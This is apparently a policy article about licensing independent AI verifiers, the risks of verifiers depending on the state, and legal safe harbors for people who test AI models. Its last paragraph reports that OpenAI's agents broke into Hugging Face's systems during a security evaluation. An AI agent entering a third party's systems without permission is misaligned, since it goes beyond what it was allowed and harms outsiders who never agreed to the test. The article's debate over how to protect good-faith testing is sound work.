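A licensed verifier would depend less on the labs and more on the state. By the test of need, control and substitutes, this dependence could be just as serious. A verifier that earned its income from compulsory assessments would need its license to survive, and one agency would control that license. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also override some state laws, which could leave verifiers with fewer alternatives.

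Governments have their own interests in AI. At the September hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to Henrys. The agency has deep technical expertise, but it also conducts espionage and might prefer to keep a model's newly discovered hacking ability secret.

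Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensor need not be a government agency. ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, relies on expert reviewers and published criteria, and colleges can appeal its decisions. An independent body might also pay better than the civil service and survive a change of administration. Fixed license terms and a right of appeal would reduce the danger further. Letting unlicensed groups keep publishing would also help, because a critic who lost a license could still be heard.

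### Legal protection for testers

Unlicensed groups can do this only if testing a model without the company's permission doesn't expose them to lawsuits. Companies have made some voluntary promises since the 2024 safe harbor letter. Companies that sign the EU code, but not those that haven't, agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure.

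Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbors that protect good-faith research and auditing only when it follows established best practices. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give much broader protection to licensed verifiers, who could be sued only for willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because one lawsuit from a lab could bankrupt a small verifier. But the Act would also stop people harmed by a dangerous model from suing a verifier that had carelessly approved it. Protecting verifiers only from suits by the companies they assess would address the main threat and still give them a legal reason to be careful.

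Lawmakers also have to decide whose testing deserves protection. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face had broken California's law on unauthorized computer access. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported. Researchers who test AI models have feared suits under the same kind of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so a safe harbor for all "AI safety testing" could protect the lab. It would be safer to protect outsiders who test a company's own models and give no one permission to enter a third party's systems.
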